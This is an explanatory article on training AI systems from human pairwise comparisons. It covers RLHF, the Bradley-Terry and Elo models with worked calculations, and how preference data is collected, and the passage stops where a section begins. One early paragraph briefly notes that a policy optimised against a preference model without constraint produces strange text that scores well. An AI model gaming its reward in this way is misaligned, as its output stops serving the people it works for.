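# Learning Human Preferences from Pairwise Comparisons

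## Why people are asked to compare instead of to define or to rate

Learning from pairwise comparisons is a way to train a computer system towards a goal that nobody has managed to write down. A person looks at two options, such as two answers to the same question, and picks the better one. A statistical model is fitted to many such choices to give each option a score, and the system is then trained to produce options with higher scores. Psychologists worked out how to turn choices into scores in the 1920s. Training a system on such scores came much later and became a standard part of building chatbots in the early 2020s.

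Human judgments are needed because reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, requires a reward, a number that measures how well the system did. The rules of a video game supply that number, but no such rules exist for a summary of an article. The common automatic measure, ROUGE, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with one written by a person. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, call it a rough proxy for quality. A summary can share nearly all its words with the human one and still get the one important fact wrong.

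A system can also learn by imitating examples of good work, but only where people can do the task themselves. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human one. A person can tell a neat backflip from a clumsy one without being able to steer the robot through either. Even where people can demonstrate the task, imitation weighs mistakes badly. Stiennon and colleagues point out that the usual imitation objective doesn't distinguish between making up a fact and choosing a different synonym, and that it trains the system to copy poor human examples as well as good ones. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that ideal answers are expensive to collect and that qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct answer to copy.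 They add that people often find it much easier to compare two candidate answers than to write the ideal one.

### The loop, followed through one example

Stiennon and colleagues trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, a 20-year-old man writes that he has his first ever date tomorrow. He will pick the girl up and they will cycle half an hour to the beach, but he has no idea what to bring or do there. The post given to the model is the *prompt*, and the summary it writes is the *response*. The model being trained is called the *policy*. It had already learned to imitate summaries written by Reddit users, and the researchers kept a frozen copy from that stage, called the *reference policy*.

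Here are two summaries of the post. In the first, written by the imitating model, the young man is going to the beach with a girl he met a few days ago and wants to know what to bring and do. In the second, which he wrote himself, it is his first date after three years in a relationship, he is terrified, and he has the same questions. A labeller, someone paid to make such judgements, makes one *pairwise comparison* by reading the post and both summaries and picking one summary. Suppose the labeller picks the first.

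The next step is to train the *preference model*, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the *score*. It starts as a copy of the language model, with a new final layer that outputs the score instead of words. Training adjusts it until the summaries that labellers chose tend to score higher than the ones they didn't. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one option to the other. Only the difference matters, so scores of 0.9 and 0.1 for our two summaries give the same probability as scores of 100.9 and 100.1, because both pairs differ by 0.8.

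The policy then trains by writing summaries. The preference model scores each one, and the learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of summary more likely. The preference model exists so that no person has to take part in this step. Christiano and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for people to judge in full. The summary project released 64,832 human comparisons, while training a policy used one million scored summaries, according to OpenAI's plain-language account, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*. A preference model whose score serves as the reward is also called a *reward model*.

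The preference model has learned from a limited range of summaries, and its scores for very different text may be worthless. A policy trained to raise the score without any constraint will eventually produce strange text that happens to score well. So the researchers subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the policy moves away from the reference policy, and they measure the distance by the *KL divergence*. For each summary the trained policy writes, they calculate how many times likelier it is under the trained policy than under the reference policy, and take the natural logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over many summaries, and it is zero when the two policies are identical. A summary that the reference policy would write once in a thousand tries and the trained policy writes once in ten contributes log 100, or about 4.6.

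After training, the policy's summary of the beach post described him as cycling to his first ever date, a bit nervous and excited, and asking for tips. The imitating model had left out the cycling and the nerves. But labellers had not yet judged summaries by this new policy, so the scores used to train it were partly extrapolated. Labellers therefore compare the new summaries, the researchers refit the preference model on old and new choices together, and the policy trains once more. One such pass is a *round*, and the whole procedure is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. Real projects are less orderly. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, changed their data collection and training as the comparisons accumulated. Even so, people preferred the summaries of their policy with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to the Reddit users' own 61%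 of the time. For a model ten times its size that had only learned to imitate, the figure was 43%.

### Why not a mark out of ten?

People use a scale from 1 to 10 differently, which makes their marks hard to compare, even though a mark seems to carry more information than a choice. If one labeller gives marks between 3 and 6 and another between 6 and 9, a 6 is the first labeller's highest mark and the second's lowest. A model fitted to the pooled marks then partly reflects who gave them. Asking each labeller only to choose between two summaries removes the effect of these different habits.

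Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, measured how much this matters by having the same experts both rate and compare. Fifteen experts, five for each of three kinds of Chinese painting, judged 150 paintings on five qualities such as composition and brush technique. They first rated every painting from 1 to 5, then compared paintings in pairs after a two-day rest. The experts' average ratings ranged from 2.30 for the harshest to 3.65 for the most generous, and their share of extreme marks (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. The experts' rankings agreed more when they were built from comparisons. Kendall's W, which is 1 when everybody ranks alike and near 0 when the rankings have nothing in common, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. All five experts in a group gave the same verdict on 42.4% of pairs when they compared directly, while their ratings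 implied the same verdict on 28.7% of those pairs.

That is decent evidence, but it has limitations. The experts always rated the paintings before comparing them, so they knew them better by the time they made comparisons, and the researchers concede that this familiarity may have played some part. Comparison also took far more time. Each painting got one rating per expert on each quality but appeared in about 24 pairs, and comparisons took about 108 of the project's 115 expert-hours. The extra judgements don't seem to explain the better agreement, since it persisted when the researchers equalised the number of judgements.

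A comparison can be quicker to make than a rating. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight people judge how well captions described images. On average, the comparisons took less time than the ratings and agreed better. Their model trained on comparisons also ordered captions almost as well as one trained on the same number of ratings (a rank correlation of 0.804 against 0.812). The group was small, but the result fits what RLHF's developers had noticed earlier. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports that people in early experiments struggled to make fine distinctions consistently when asked for an absolute number. Christiano and colleagues had the same experience with clips of simulated robots. They also tried giving the learner each clip's true numerical reward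 instead of comparisons. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better than even these perfect ratings, probably because the rewards varied so widely in size that they were hard to predict. On Atari games, neither was consistently better.

Comparisons don't show how good an item is in absolute terms. A labeller who picks the better of two bad summaries leaves no record that both were bad. Zhao and colleagues needed ratings to fix this, and used paintings whose marks the experts agreed on as fixed points for the scale. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) argues for mixing the two methods, because ratings can be cheaper and easier to give, while comparisons are better for ordering the top contenders once those have been identified. Comparisons also have other weaknesses. When language models are the judges, comparisons are more likely than separate scores to show a preference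 for the first or the longer answer, according to *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025). *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found that ratings and rankings were inconsistent with each other, whether people or AI systems gave them, so the answer depends partly on the form of the question.

A policy can be trained without the missing level. The policy has to learn which of its possible responses to a prompt to make more likely, and the order of the responses and the gaps between them are enough for that.

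### Where the method came from

In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone published the law of comparative judgment. He assumed that the impression an object makes on a person varies from one occasion to the next around a typical value, following a bell curve, and that the person picks whichever object makes the stronger impression at that moment. Two objects of nearly equal appeal will then each win about half the time, while a large imbalance in wins suggests that their typical values are far apart. Counting choices therefore yields a scale without asking anyone for a numerical rating.

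The mathematician Ernst Zermelo found a closely related model soon afterwards, while working out how to rank chess players in a tournament where not everybody had played each other. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered Zermelo's model in 1952, and it is named after them. With suitable scaling, its curve stays within about one percentage point of Thurstone's. In 1959, R. Duncan Luce gave it a deeper justification with the choice axiom, which holds that the odds between two options don't depend on which other options are available. If a diner picks soup over salad two times to one, adding a sandwich to the menu should not change that ratio. People whose choices obey the axiom behave as if each option had a fixed weight and they chose it with probability proportional to that weight, which is the Bradley-Terry model when there are only two options.

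Around 2011 and 2012, several groups applied comparisons to reinforcement learning. Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag used preferences between whole runs of an agent. Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli used shorter stretches of behaviour and simulated the answers instead of asking people. Johannes Fürnkranz and colleagues set out a formal framework. The tasks were small. According to Christiano and colleagues, Akrour's group used continuous tasks with at most four degrees of freedom and assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of hand-coded features.

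In 2017 Christiano and colleagues replaced the hand-coded features with deep neural networks and shortened the clips to a second or two. They gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group for less than ten times the human effort. Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to a version of the language model GPT-2. Their labellers picked the best of four texts, so that each prompt they read yielded more information. With 5,000 of these picks, they trained a model whose descriptive writing people preferred to the original's 86% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues returned to pairs in 2020, and in 2022 OpenAI used the method to train a general assistant, InstructGPT.

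### Human comparisons at the end of 2026

Human choices are now one training signal among several. When a program can check an answer, such as a solution to a mathematics problem or code that must pass its tests, developers reward the policy for passing the check instead of asking people for preferences. Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, says developers use preferences when there is no right answer, such as when judging which of two poems is better or which of two tones is kinder. Programs can also do some of the comparing. For the instruction "respond in all lowercase", a developer samples one response with the instruction and one without it, then uses a few lines of code to confirm which one complies. Lambert reports that in narrow areas like this, such pairs can be better training data than human judgements of quality.

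Written rubrics suit some tasks that fall between those a test can check and those that depend on taste. People list once what a good response must contain, and a grader, often another language model, marks each response against the list. AI judges can also make comparisons. Because expert labels cost too much at the scale of a training set, Zhao and colleagues had a model that reads images and text compare unlabelled paintings, then trained the same model on its own judgements. Its rank correlation with the expert scores rose from 0.504 to 0.709. Human judgements no longer supplied the training data, but they were still needed to show that the model had improved.

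Laboratories also still collect human choices for training. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) says that paid workers help improve its models through "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. It also says that later training aims to produce an assistant whose behaviour matches the values in a written constitution, so Anthropic uses these choices alongside a goal that is at least partly written down. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (November 2025) lists human-preference data alongside reinforcement learning data. Google also offers preference tuning to its customers, who supply prompts with two responses each, one marked as preferred. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* says the method is for subjective preferences that are hard to define.

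Comparisons are also used to evaluate finished models. Lambert reports that Arena, a public website where visitors choose between the answers of two models, reached annualised revenue of about $100 million in 2026, within about eight months of starting to sell such tests to companies. It is harder to say how much human choices contribute to the training of any one model. Lambert calls the collection and processing of preference data the most opaque part of the later stages of training, and outsiders cannot check whether a finished model reflects the instructions its labellers received. Any figure for the human share of the training signal in a 2026 model would therefore be a guess.

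## Turning comparisons into scores with the Bradley-Terry model

The two beach summaries had scores of 0.9 and 0.1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that gap of 0.8 means a person should prefer the higher-scoring summary about 69% of the time. Fitting a preference model reverses this calculation by starting with a set of recorded choices and finding the scores that best explain them.

### The formula

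Give every option a positive number, its strength, written w. The chance that a person prefers A to B is A's share of their combined strength:

P(A over B) = w(A) / (w(A) + w(B))

If A has strength 3 and B has strength 1, A wins three times in four. The score s is the natural logarithm of the strength. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by w(A) gives the same formula in terms of scores:

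P(A over B) = σ(s(A) − s(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A score gap of 0 gives a 50% chance of winning, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Each extra point multiplies the odds (the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing) by e, about 2.72.

### Where the formula comes from

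*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects more than twenty ways to derive this formula. Two of them matter most for human choices.

One derivation of the Bradley-Terry model starts from Thurstone's idea that a person picks whichever option makes the stronger impression at that moment. It assumes that each impression equals the option's score plus random noise, drawn independently for each option from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. Gumbel noise falls below x with probability exp(−e^(−x)).

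If A's impression has the value x, B loses when its noise falls below x − s(B), which has probability exp(−w(B) e^(−x)). The probability density of A's impression at x is w(A) e^(−x) exp(−w(A) e^(−x)). Multiplying these two expressions and integrating over all x gives the chance that A wins. Substituting t = e^(−x) turns the integral into that of w(A) exp(−(w(A) + w(B)) t) from zero to infinity, which is w(A) / (w(A) + w(B)). The difference between two independent Gumbel noises therefore has a logistic distribution.

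Hamilton and colleagues report a 1967 argument by Thompson and Singh for why the noise in people's impressions might be Gumbel. If an impression is the average of many small stimuli, its noise follows the normal bell curve, which gives Thurstone's model. If it is the strongest of many small stimuli, its noise is Gumbel for many common kinds of stimulus, which gives Bradley-Terry. Choices rarely contain enough information to test this explanation because, as Hamilton and colleagues note, the two fitted models are usually very similar. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, Bradley-Terry predicts that A beats C 90.3% of the time and Thurstone's model predicts 91.4%. Their predictions differ more for rare upsets. If both of those win rates were 95%, C would beat A once in about 360 tries under Bradley-Terry and once in about 2,000 under Thurstone's model.

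The noise also sets the unit of the scores. If labellers become careless and the noise in their judgments doubles, every fitted gap between the same options halves. A small gap can therefore mean that two options are almost equally good or that labellers compared them carelessly.

The other derivation assumes Luce's choice axiom instead of noise. Suppose people offered A, B and C pick them 65%, 28% and 7% of the time. The axiom implies that people offered only A and B keep the same odds between those two, so they pick A with probability 65 / (65 + 28), or about 70%. If we define each option's strength as the share of choices it gets when all three are offered, this calculation is the Bradley-Terry formula.

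The axiom has a famous counterexample, the red bus and the blue bus. A commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus the other half. The bus company adds a blue bus on the same route. Under the axiom, the car and the red bus must keep equal odds, so each of the three options gets a third of the trips. A real commuter would presumably keep driving half the time and split the other half between the buses. The axiom fails here because the noise derivation assumes independent noises, but whatever makes the commuter favour one bus on a given morning also makes them favour the other.

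Something similar can happen with texts. If two copies of a summary are identical except for a typo in one, nearly everybody will pick the clean copy, which implies a large gap in score. Yet the two copies may do almost equally well against a third, quite different summary, which implies a small gap.

### What the model assumes

The model gives each option a single score. With 100 options there are 4,950 pairs, each of which could have its own probability, but the model describes them all with only 99 free numbers (one of the 100 scores can be set to zero). Because the pairs share these scores, the model can predict the result for a pair that nobody has compared. However, it cannot represent cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Whether real choices are cyclic has to be checked against the data.

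The model also assumes that only the difference between two scores matters. A gap of 1 between two terrible summaries gives the same odds as a gap of 1 between two excellent ones. Odds therefore multiply along a chain of comparisons, so if A is preferred to B by 2 to 1, and B to C by 3 to 1, then A must be preferred to C by 6 to 1. The statistician I. J. Good showed in 1955 that this multiplication rule is enough to derive the whole model.

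The judgements also have to be independent of each other, given the scores. If one labeller sees the same pair ten times and remembers the earlier answer, the ten answers carry little more information than one, and the fitted scores will look more certain than they are. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard analysis also assumes that the choice of which pairs to compare doesn't depend on how good the options are.

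Finally, the judges must come from one fixed population. A win rate of 70% might mean that every judge picks A seven times in ten, or that seven judges in ten always pick A. The formula is the same in both cases, and the scores describe the group as a whole. But if experts compare A with B while the general public compares B with C, the combined scores may describe neither group.

### Fitting three scores by hand

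Suppose people compare three summaries, A, B and C, judging each pair ten times. A beats B 7 times, B beats C 8 times and A beats C 9 times. In total, A has 16 wins, B has 11 and C has 3.

The *likelihood* is the probability that the model gives to exactly these choices. Because the judgements are independent, their probabilities multiply:

L = P(A over B)⁷ × P(B over A)³ × P(B over C)⁸ × P(C over B)² × P(A over C)⁹ × P(C over A)

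Maximum likelihood estimation picks the scores that make L as large as possible. The logarithm of L is easier to work with because it is a sum rather than a product, and the same scores maximize both. If all three scores are equal, every probability is one half and the log-likelihood is 30 × ln 0.5, or −20.79.

To improve the scores, we can use the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to each one, which shows which way to move it. This slope equals the option's actual wins minus the wins predicted from the current scores. With equal scores, each summary should win 10 of its 20 comparisons, so the slopes are +6 for A, +1 for B and −7 for C. A's score should therefore go up a lot, B's slightly, and C's down. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of course slides, describes this as learning from surprise, since results that match the prediction produce almost no change.

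At the peak the slopes are all zero, which means that every option's predicted wins equal its actual wins. For A this condition reads

16 = 10 × w(A) / (w(A) + w(B)) + 10 × w(A) / (w(A) + w(C))

No general formula solves such equations directly. Zermelo's method rearranges them so that w(A) stands alone on the left:

w(A) = 16 / [10 / (w(A) + w(B)) + 10 / (w(A) + w(C))]

The right-hand side still contains w(A), so we put in the current guesses, calculate new ones and repeat. Starting with all strengths at 1, the first pass gives 16/10 = 1.6 for A, 11/10 = 1.1 for B and 3/10 = 0.3 for C. We then divide each strength by C's, so that C's score is zero, and take logarithms. After one pass, the scores are 1.67 for A, 1.30 for B and 0 for C.

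Zermelo's method always gets to the answer, but slowly. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, groups the same terms differently:

w(A) = [7 w(B) / (w(A) + w(B)) + 9 w(C) / (w(A) + w(C))] / [3 / (w(A) + w(B)) + 1 / (w(A) + w(C))]

The numerator covers A's wins and the denominator covers its losses. If we start again from 1, A's new strength is 8/2 = 4. We immediately use this value to update B, which gets 6.4/2.4 = 2.67. We then use both new values to update C, which gets 0.57. The table shows the scores of A and B after each pass, with C's score fixed at zero.

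| Pass | A, Zermelo | B, Zermelo | A, Newman | B, Newman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.67 | 1.30 | 1.96 | 1.55 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.43 | 2.25 | 1.36 |
| 3 | 2.09 | 1.41 | 2.21 | 1.38 |
| 4 | 2.14 | 1.40 | 2.22 | 1.38 |

Newman's rule has converged after four passes, and Zermelo's needs roughly ten more. The final strengths are 9.17, 3.96 and 1, and the scores are 2.22, 1.38 and 0. These strengths give A a 69.8% chance of beating B, B a 79.8% chance of beating C, and A a 90.2% chance of beating C. The log-likelihood has risen to −14.36, which makes the recorded choices about 620 times as probable as with equal scores.

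The predictions differ slightly from 70%, 80% and 90% because the data don't quite follow the multiplication rule. The observed odds of 7/3 and 4 multiply to 9.33, but A's observed odds against C were 9. The fit spreads this small discrepancy over all three pairs.

Newman found his rule to be over a hundred times faster than Zermelo's on some data. But *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (Han, Lu and Xu, 2026) proves that Newman's rule can fail to converge if all the strengths are updated at once instead of one after another. Suppose there are only two options and A beats B 7 times in 10, so the correct ratio of their strengths is 7/3. Updating either strength alone would fully correct the ratio, so updating both at once overshoots. Starting from a ratio of 1, the first update gives 49/9, or about 5.44, the next gives 1 again, and the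 ratio alternates between these two values forever.

#### What the fit leaves out

The fitted scores depend only on how many times each option won and how often each pair was compared, not on which opponents it beat. Suppose that A had instead beaten B 9 times, B had beaten C 10 times, and A had beaten C only 7 times. The totals would still be 16, 11 and 3, so the scores would still be 2.22, 1.38 and 0, and they would still predict that A beats C 90% of the time. The likelihood would also be the same, so finding the mismatch requires checking the predictions against the results for each pair.

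The margin of error for the scores must also be calculated separately. The usual approximation, based on how sharply the log-likelihood curves at its peak, gives a standard error of about 0.61 for the gap of 0.84 between A and B. The 95% interval runs from about −0.4 to 2.0, which includes zero. So these thirty comparisons are not enough to be confident that people prefer A to B, although A's lead over C is clear.

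### When the comparisons don't determine the scores

As with the beach summaries, adding the same number to every score doesn't change any prediction. Adding 5, for example, multiplies every strength by e⁵, which cancels out of the fraction. No amount of data can therefore determine where zero is, so we have to choose. We can set C's score to zero, or we can make the scores average zero, which in our example gives 1.02, 0.18 and −1.20. Newman prefers the second convention because each strength can then be read as the odds of beating an average option, which are 2.77 to 1 for A.

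For the same reason, it is hard to set a trustworthy threshold score above which a reward model's output means a response is good enough, as *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) points out.

A worse problem appears when some options are never compared with others, even indirectly. Suppose people compare A with B and C with D, but never compare an option from one pair with an option from the other. We could add 5 to the scores of C and D without changing the probability of any recorded choice, so we can't tell from the data whether all four are equally good or C and D are far better. A single chain of comparisons is enough to link the options. In our earlier example, if nobody had compared A with C, the gap between their scores would have been ln(7/3) + ln 4 = 2.23, which predicts a 90.3% win rate for A.

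Linking all the options takes only a small fraction of the possible comparisons. With 1,000 options there are 499,500 possible pairs. If we pick 5,000 of them at random, they will connect all the options about 95% of the time, by a standard result on random networks. Fang and colleagues report that, with enough options, maximum likelihood recovers every score accurately once the number of pairs is of roughly this order.

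#### The option that always wins

Even linked options may have no finite scores. If A beats B ten times out of ten, a gap of 2 between their scores gives that record a probability of 28%, a gap of 5 gives it 93%, and a gap of 10 gives it 99.95%. A bigger gap always fits better, so no finite gap fits best. Newman's rule immediately divides by zero because an unbeaten option has no losses, while under Zermelo's rule the gap keeps growing.

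If the options in one group win every comparison with the options in another, the estimated gap between the groups' scores is infinite, even if every option in the stronger group has lost to another member of that group. L. R. Ford showed in 1957 that the scores are finite exactly when, however we split the options into two groups, each group contains an option that has beaten one from the other.

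The usual remedy is *regularisation*, which pulls the scores mildly towards moderate values. One version subtracts from the log-likelihood a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared scores. This is equivalent to assuming in advance that the scores follow a bell curve centred on zero. The penalty also fixes the zero point of the scale, since it is smallest when the scores average zero.

Newman suggests starting instead from the assumption that an option's chance of beating an average one is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. This amounts to giving each option one imaginary win and one imaginary loss against an opponent with a score of zero. The unbeaten A then leads B by 2.76 instead of infinity, and its predicted win rate is 94%, which seems sensible after ten wins out of ten. But the assumption also shrinks scores when the data were already adequate. In our three-way example,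 the scores fall from 2.22 and 1.38 to 1.98 and 1.22, and the predictions fall to 68%, 77% and 88%. With more comparisons, the two imaginary ones would matter less.

For language models, regularisation alone is not enough. Fang and colleagues list HH-RLHF, a public collection of about 160,000 human comparisons between chatbot responses, as having about 320,000 different responses, or two new ones for every comparison. If each response had its own free score, it would have only a single win or loss to determine that score, and no comparison would be linked to any other. A neural network avoids this by calculating scores from the text, so training on one pair also changes the scores of other responses. Training still maximises the same log-likelihood. Chatbot Arena compares whole models instead of single responses. Fang and colleagues count about 136,000 comparisons between 53 models there,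 and giving each model its own score works well.

### Ties

People sometimes find two options equally good, but the Bradley-Terry formula doesn't allow for ties. Discarding ties loses evidence that the two options' scores are close. Two extensions from around 1970 include ties as a possible outcome.

Rao and Kupper's version, from 1967, gives the judge a threshold. A wins only if its impression beats B's by more than a certain margin, and anything closer is a tie. Roger Davidson's version, from 1970, adds a third term to the fraction:

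P(A over B) = w(A) / (w(A) + w(B) + κ √(w(A) w(B)))

P(tie) = κ √(w(A) w(B)) / (w(A) + w(B) + κ √(w(A) w(B)))

The number κ, which we fit along with the scores, controls how common ties are. When κ is zero, the model reduces to the ordinary one. Two equal options tie with probability κ / (2 + κ), so they tie 26% of the time if κ is 0.7. With the same κ and our gap of 0.84, A wins 53% of comparisons, B wins 23% and 24% are ties. A wins 70% of the comparisons that aren't ties, as before.

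A tie can also keep an option's score finite when it would otherwise be infinite. If A beats B nine times and ties once, an infinite gap would make the tie impossible, so the best-fitting gap is finite.

### Elo ratings are the same model, fitted one comparison at a time

Arpad Elo developed his rating system for chess players in the late 1950s. After each game, it adjusts only the two players' ratings. The system has since spread to many other contests, including football, where FIFA adopted it for national teams in 2018, and to comparisons between language models.

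Elo ratings are Bradley-Terry scores on a different scale. A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of 10 to 1, so one unit of Bradley-Terry score equals 400 / ln 10, or about 174 Elo points. In our example, A would be rated about 385 Elo points above C.

After each game, the rule changes a player's rating by

K × (result − predicted chance of winning)

where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is a step size chosen in advance. Suppose a player rated 1500 meets one rated 1600, with K set to 32. The lower-rated player's predicted chance is 1 / (1 + 10^(100/400)), or 36%. If that player wins anyway, the rating rises by 32 × 0.64, or about 20 points, to 1520. The opponent loses the same amount and drops to about 1580. Had the favourite won, only about 12 points would have changed hands.

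This is the slope from our hand calculation, applied to a single comparison. The log-likelihood of one game is ln σ(s(winner) − s(loser)). Its slope with respect to the winner's score is 1 minus the winner's predicted chance of winning, and its slope with respect to the loser's score is the negative of that. Elo's rule changes each score by a fixed fraction of its slope. A K of 32 corresponds to a fraction of 0.18 when we measure in scores instead of rating points. Statisticians call this procedure stochastic gradient ascent, and neural preference models learn in much the same way, in small steps on a few comparisons at a time. *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm* (Szczecinski and Djebbi, 2019) gives the full derivation. Elo seems to have relied on intuition, since his derivation had no formal criterion for the best ratings. His original rule used Thurstone's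 normal curve, and *Simplified Kalman filter for online rating* (2021) shows that it was not a true gradient step for that model. The modern logistic version is a true gradient step for the Bradley-Terry model.

Chess players draw often, and Elo's rule counts a draw as half a win. Szczecinski and Djebbi showed that this rule is justified if draws follow Davidson's model with κ equal to 2, which implies that equal players draw half their games. In ten seasons of English Premier League football, only about a quarter of matches were draws. A smaller κ predicted the results only slightly better in some seasons, most clearly in those with few draws.

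The larger weakness of Elo's rule is that the order of the games matters. Suppose two players start level and A wins 7 games out of 10, again with K at 32. If A wins the first seven and loses the last three, A finishes 43 points ahead. If the three losses come first, A finishes 127 points ahead. The maximum-likelihood gap is 147 points in both cases. Elo's rule gives recent games more weight, which is partly useful for human players because their skill changes. A finished language model doesn't change between comparisons, so the order only adds noise to its score.

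More games do not remove this noise, because with a fixed K every new result moves the ratings and they never settle. Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti (2024), in *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains*, prove that each player's average rating over a long stretch of games comes close to the true value. A small bias remains. Their upper bound on it shrinks with the square root of the step size, so halving the bound takes a step a quarter as large. Their result requires fixed skills and the same links between players as any other fit. When the whole record of comparisons is available, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends fitting the Bradley-Terry model to all of it at once, which makes the order of the comparisons irrelevant.

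## Collecting comparisons that say what people want

The Bradley-Terry fit turns any set of choices into scores, even careless, biased or misinformed ones. What the scores mean depends on who made the choices, what they saw and what question they answered. Collecting good comparisons is expensive. Lambert says a typical contract with a data supplier costs about $500,000, and the buyer throws out much of the first batches while the two sides are still settling their goals and methods.

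*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes in unusual detail how researchers at Anthropic collected comparisons to train an assistant that was both helpful and harmless. The researchers advise others not to copy one of their decisions.

### Prompts and the policies that answer them

Bai and colleagues let paid crowdworkers write the prompts. A worker asked a language model for help with any text-only task, saw two responses, picked one and continued the conversation. A typical conversation yielded about four comparisons. The researchers reasoned that human judgement is most useful where people have intuitions they can easily express but can't formalise, so they wanted the tasks to be familiar. The drawback was a narrow range of contributors, with about 20 workers accounting for some 80% of the data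 when the researchers reviewed the most prolific ones.

Arena, which *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes under its original name, reaches more people. Visitors type their own questions and vote before the site reveals which models answered. These prompts reflect what people ask, but the data needs filtering. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, limiting the copies of the most repeated prompts removes around 10% of votes. The site also discards votes from conversations in which the user tried to identify the model. Only 5.5% of prompts meet Arena's standard for expert-level questions, so a developer who wants to improve a model's legal or scientific work may have to pay experts to write prompts.

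Chat services can also interrupt ordinary use to collect comparisons. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a chat service that sometimes shows users two answers side by side in the middle of their own conversations. In March 2026, Arena similarly began turning 10% of its one-model chats into comparisons. These chats had longer, harder prompts and more coding.

Researchers must next decide which policies will supply the responses. Bai and colleagues used three sources. The first, a language model trained to behave like a helpful assistant but not trained on preferences, yielded about 44,000 comparisons of helpfulness. For the second, they usually generated 16 responses from that model and used an early preference model to pick the best, which yielded about 52,000 comparisons. The third, a series of policies already trained on preferences, yielded about 22,000. The later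 sources were needed because a preference model trained only on mediocre responses has little basis for ranking good ones.

Bai and colleagues tested their preference model on a question about how US presidential elections work, using two responses written by researchers. In one, the writer admitted to not knowing the answer. The other was fluent but put the total number of electors at 270, when there are 538. The model strongly favoured the wrong answer. Bai and colleagues suggest that this may be because all its training responses had come from language models, so text written by people was unfamiliar to it.

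Better responses are also harder to tell apart. *Aya Model* (2024) compared human and GPT-4 verdicts on responses in several languages. In English, the two agreed on 81.5% of pairs when Aya was compared with an older model, mT0, but on only 64.0% when it was compared with a safety-trained version of itself. Researchers can also look for the pairs their current preference model is least certain about.

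### One response, two or several

Ziegler and colleagues had labellers pick the best of four texts to get more information from each prompt. Ranking all the responses gives even more, because a ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs. The labellers for InstructGPT ranked between four and nine responses at a time, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs. These pairs are not independent judgements, although the standard fit assumes they are. A labeller who misreads one of nine responses may get all eight of its pairs wrong.

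Judging one response at a time is simpler still, but people agree less when they rate responses in isolation than when they compare them, as with the experts on Chinese painting. AI judges show a similar pattern. In *QuRating* (2024), GPT-3.5 ordered documents by writing style, either by comparing every pair or by giving each document a mark from 1 to 10. Its order had a rank correlation with the human judgements of 0.79 when it compared and 0.61 when it gave marks. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) had two AI judges assess six candidate answers to each of 300 situations. The judges agreed on the direction of 87.7% of pairs when comparing and 74.6% when scoring separately. By the paper's estimate, separate scoring would need about seven judge calls per candidate to be as reliable as comparison with 1.6.

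Seeing two responses together helps judges even when they have to give each one its own grade. *MENLO* (2025), a study of writing quality in 47 languages, found that AI judges graded more accurately when they saw both responses than when they saw one response and three graded examples.

*Elo-Evolve* (2026) reports that comparisons were 4.5 times less noisy than absolute scores, but this figure deserves caution because it relies on Thurstone's model, which doesn't describe the judgements well. Under that model, judges should become more accurate as the difference in quality grows. Accuracy instead went from 55.1% at the smallest gap to 64.4% at the third, then fell to 56.2% at the fourth and largest. That gap had only 53 pairs, which may explain part of the drop.

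Comparing responses also changes what judges pay attention to. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* argues that putting two responses side by side amplifies small differences in tone or style that may not matter. In *Peering Through Preferences*, annotators scored responses from 1 to 7, seeing them either alone or in pairs. The two sets of scores implied inconsistent preferences in 58% of 500 comparisons. The researchers attributed this to annotators focusing on different qualities in each setting.

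Rankings built from many judgements can be more stable than this suggests. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), Bradley-Terry scores from people's pairwise comparisons of texts had a rank correlation of 0.85 with experts' direct ratings of the same texts. The form of the question may therefore change many individual judgements without changing the overall order much.

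### What the question asks

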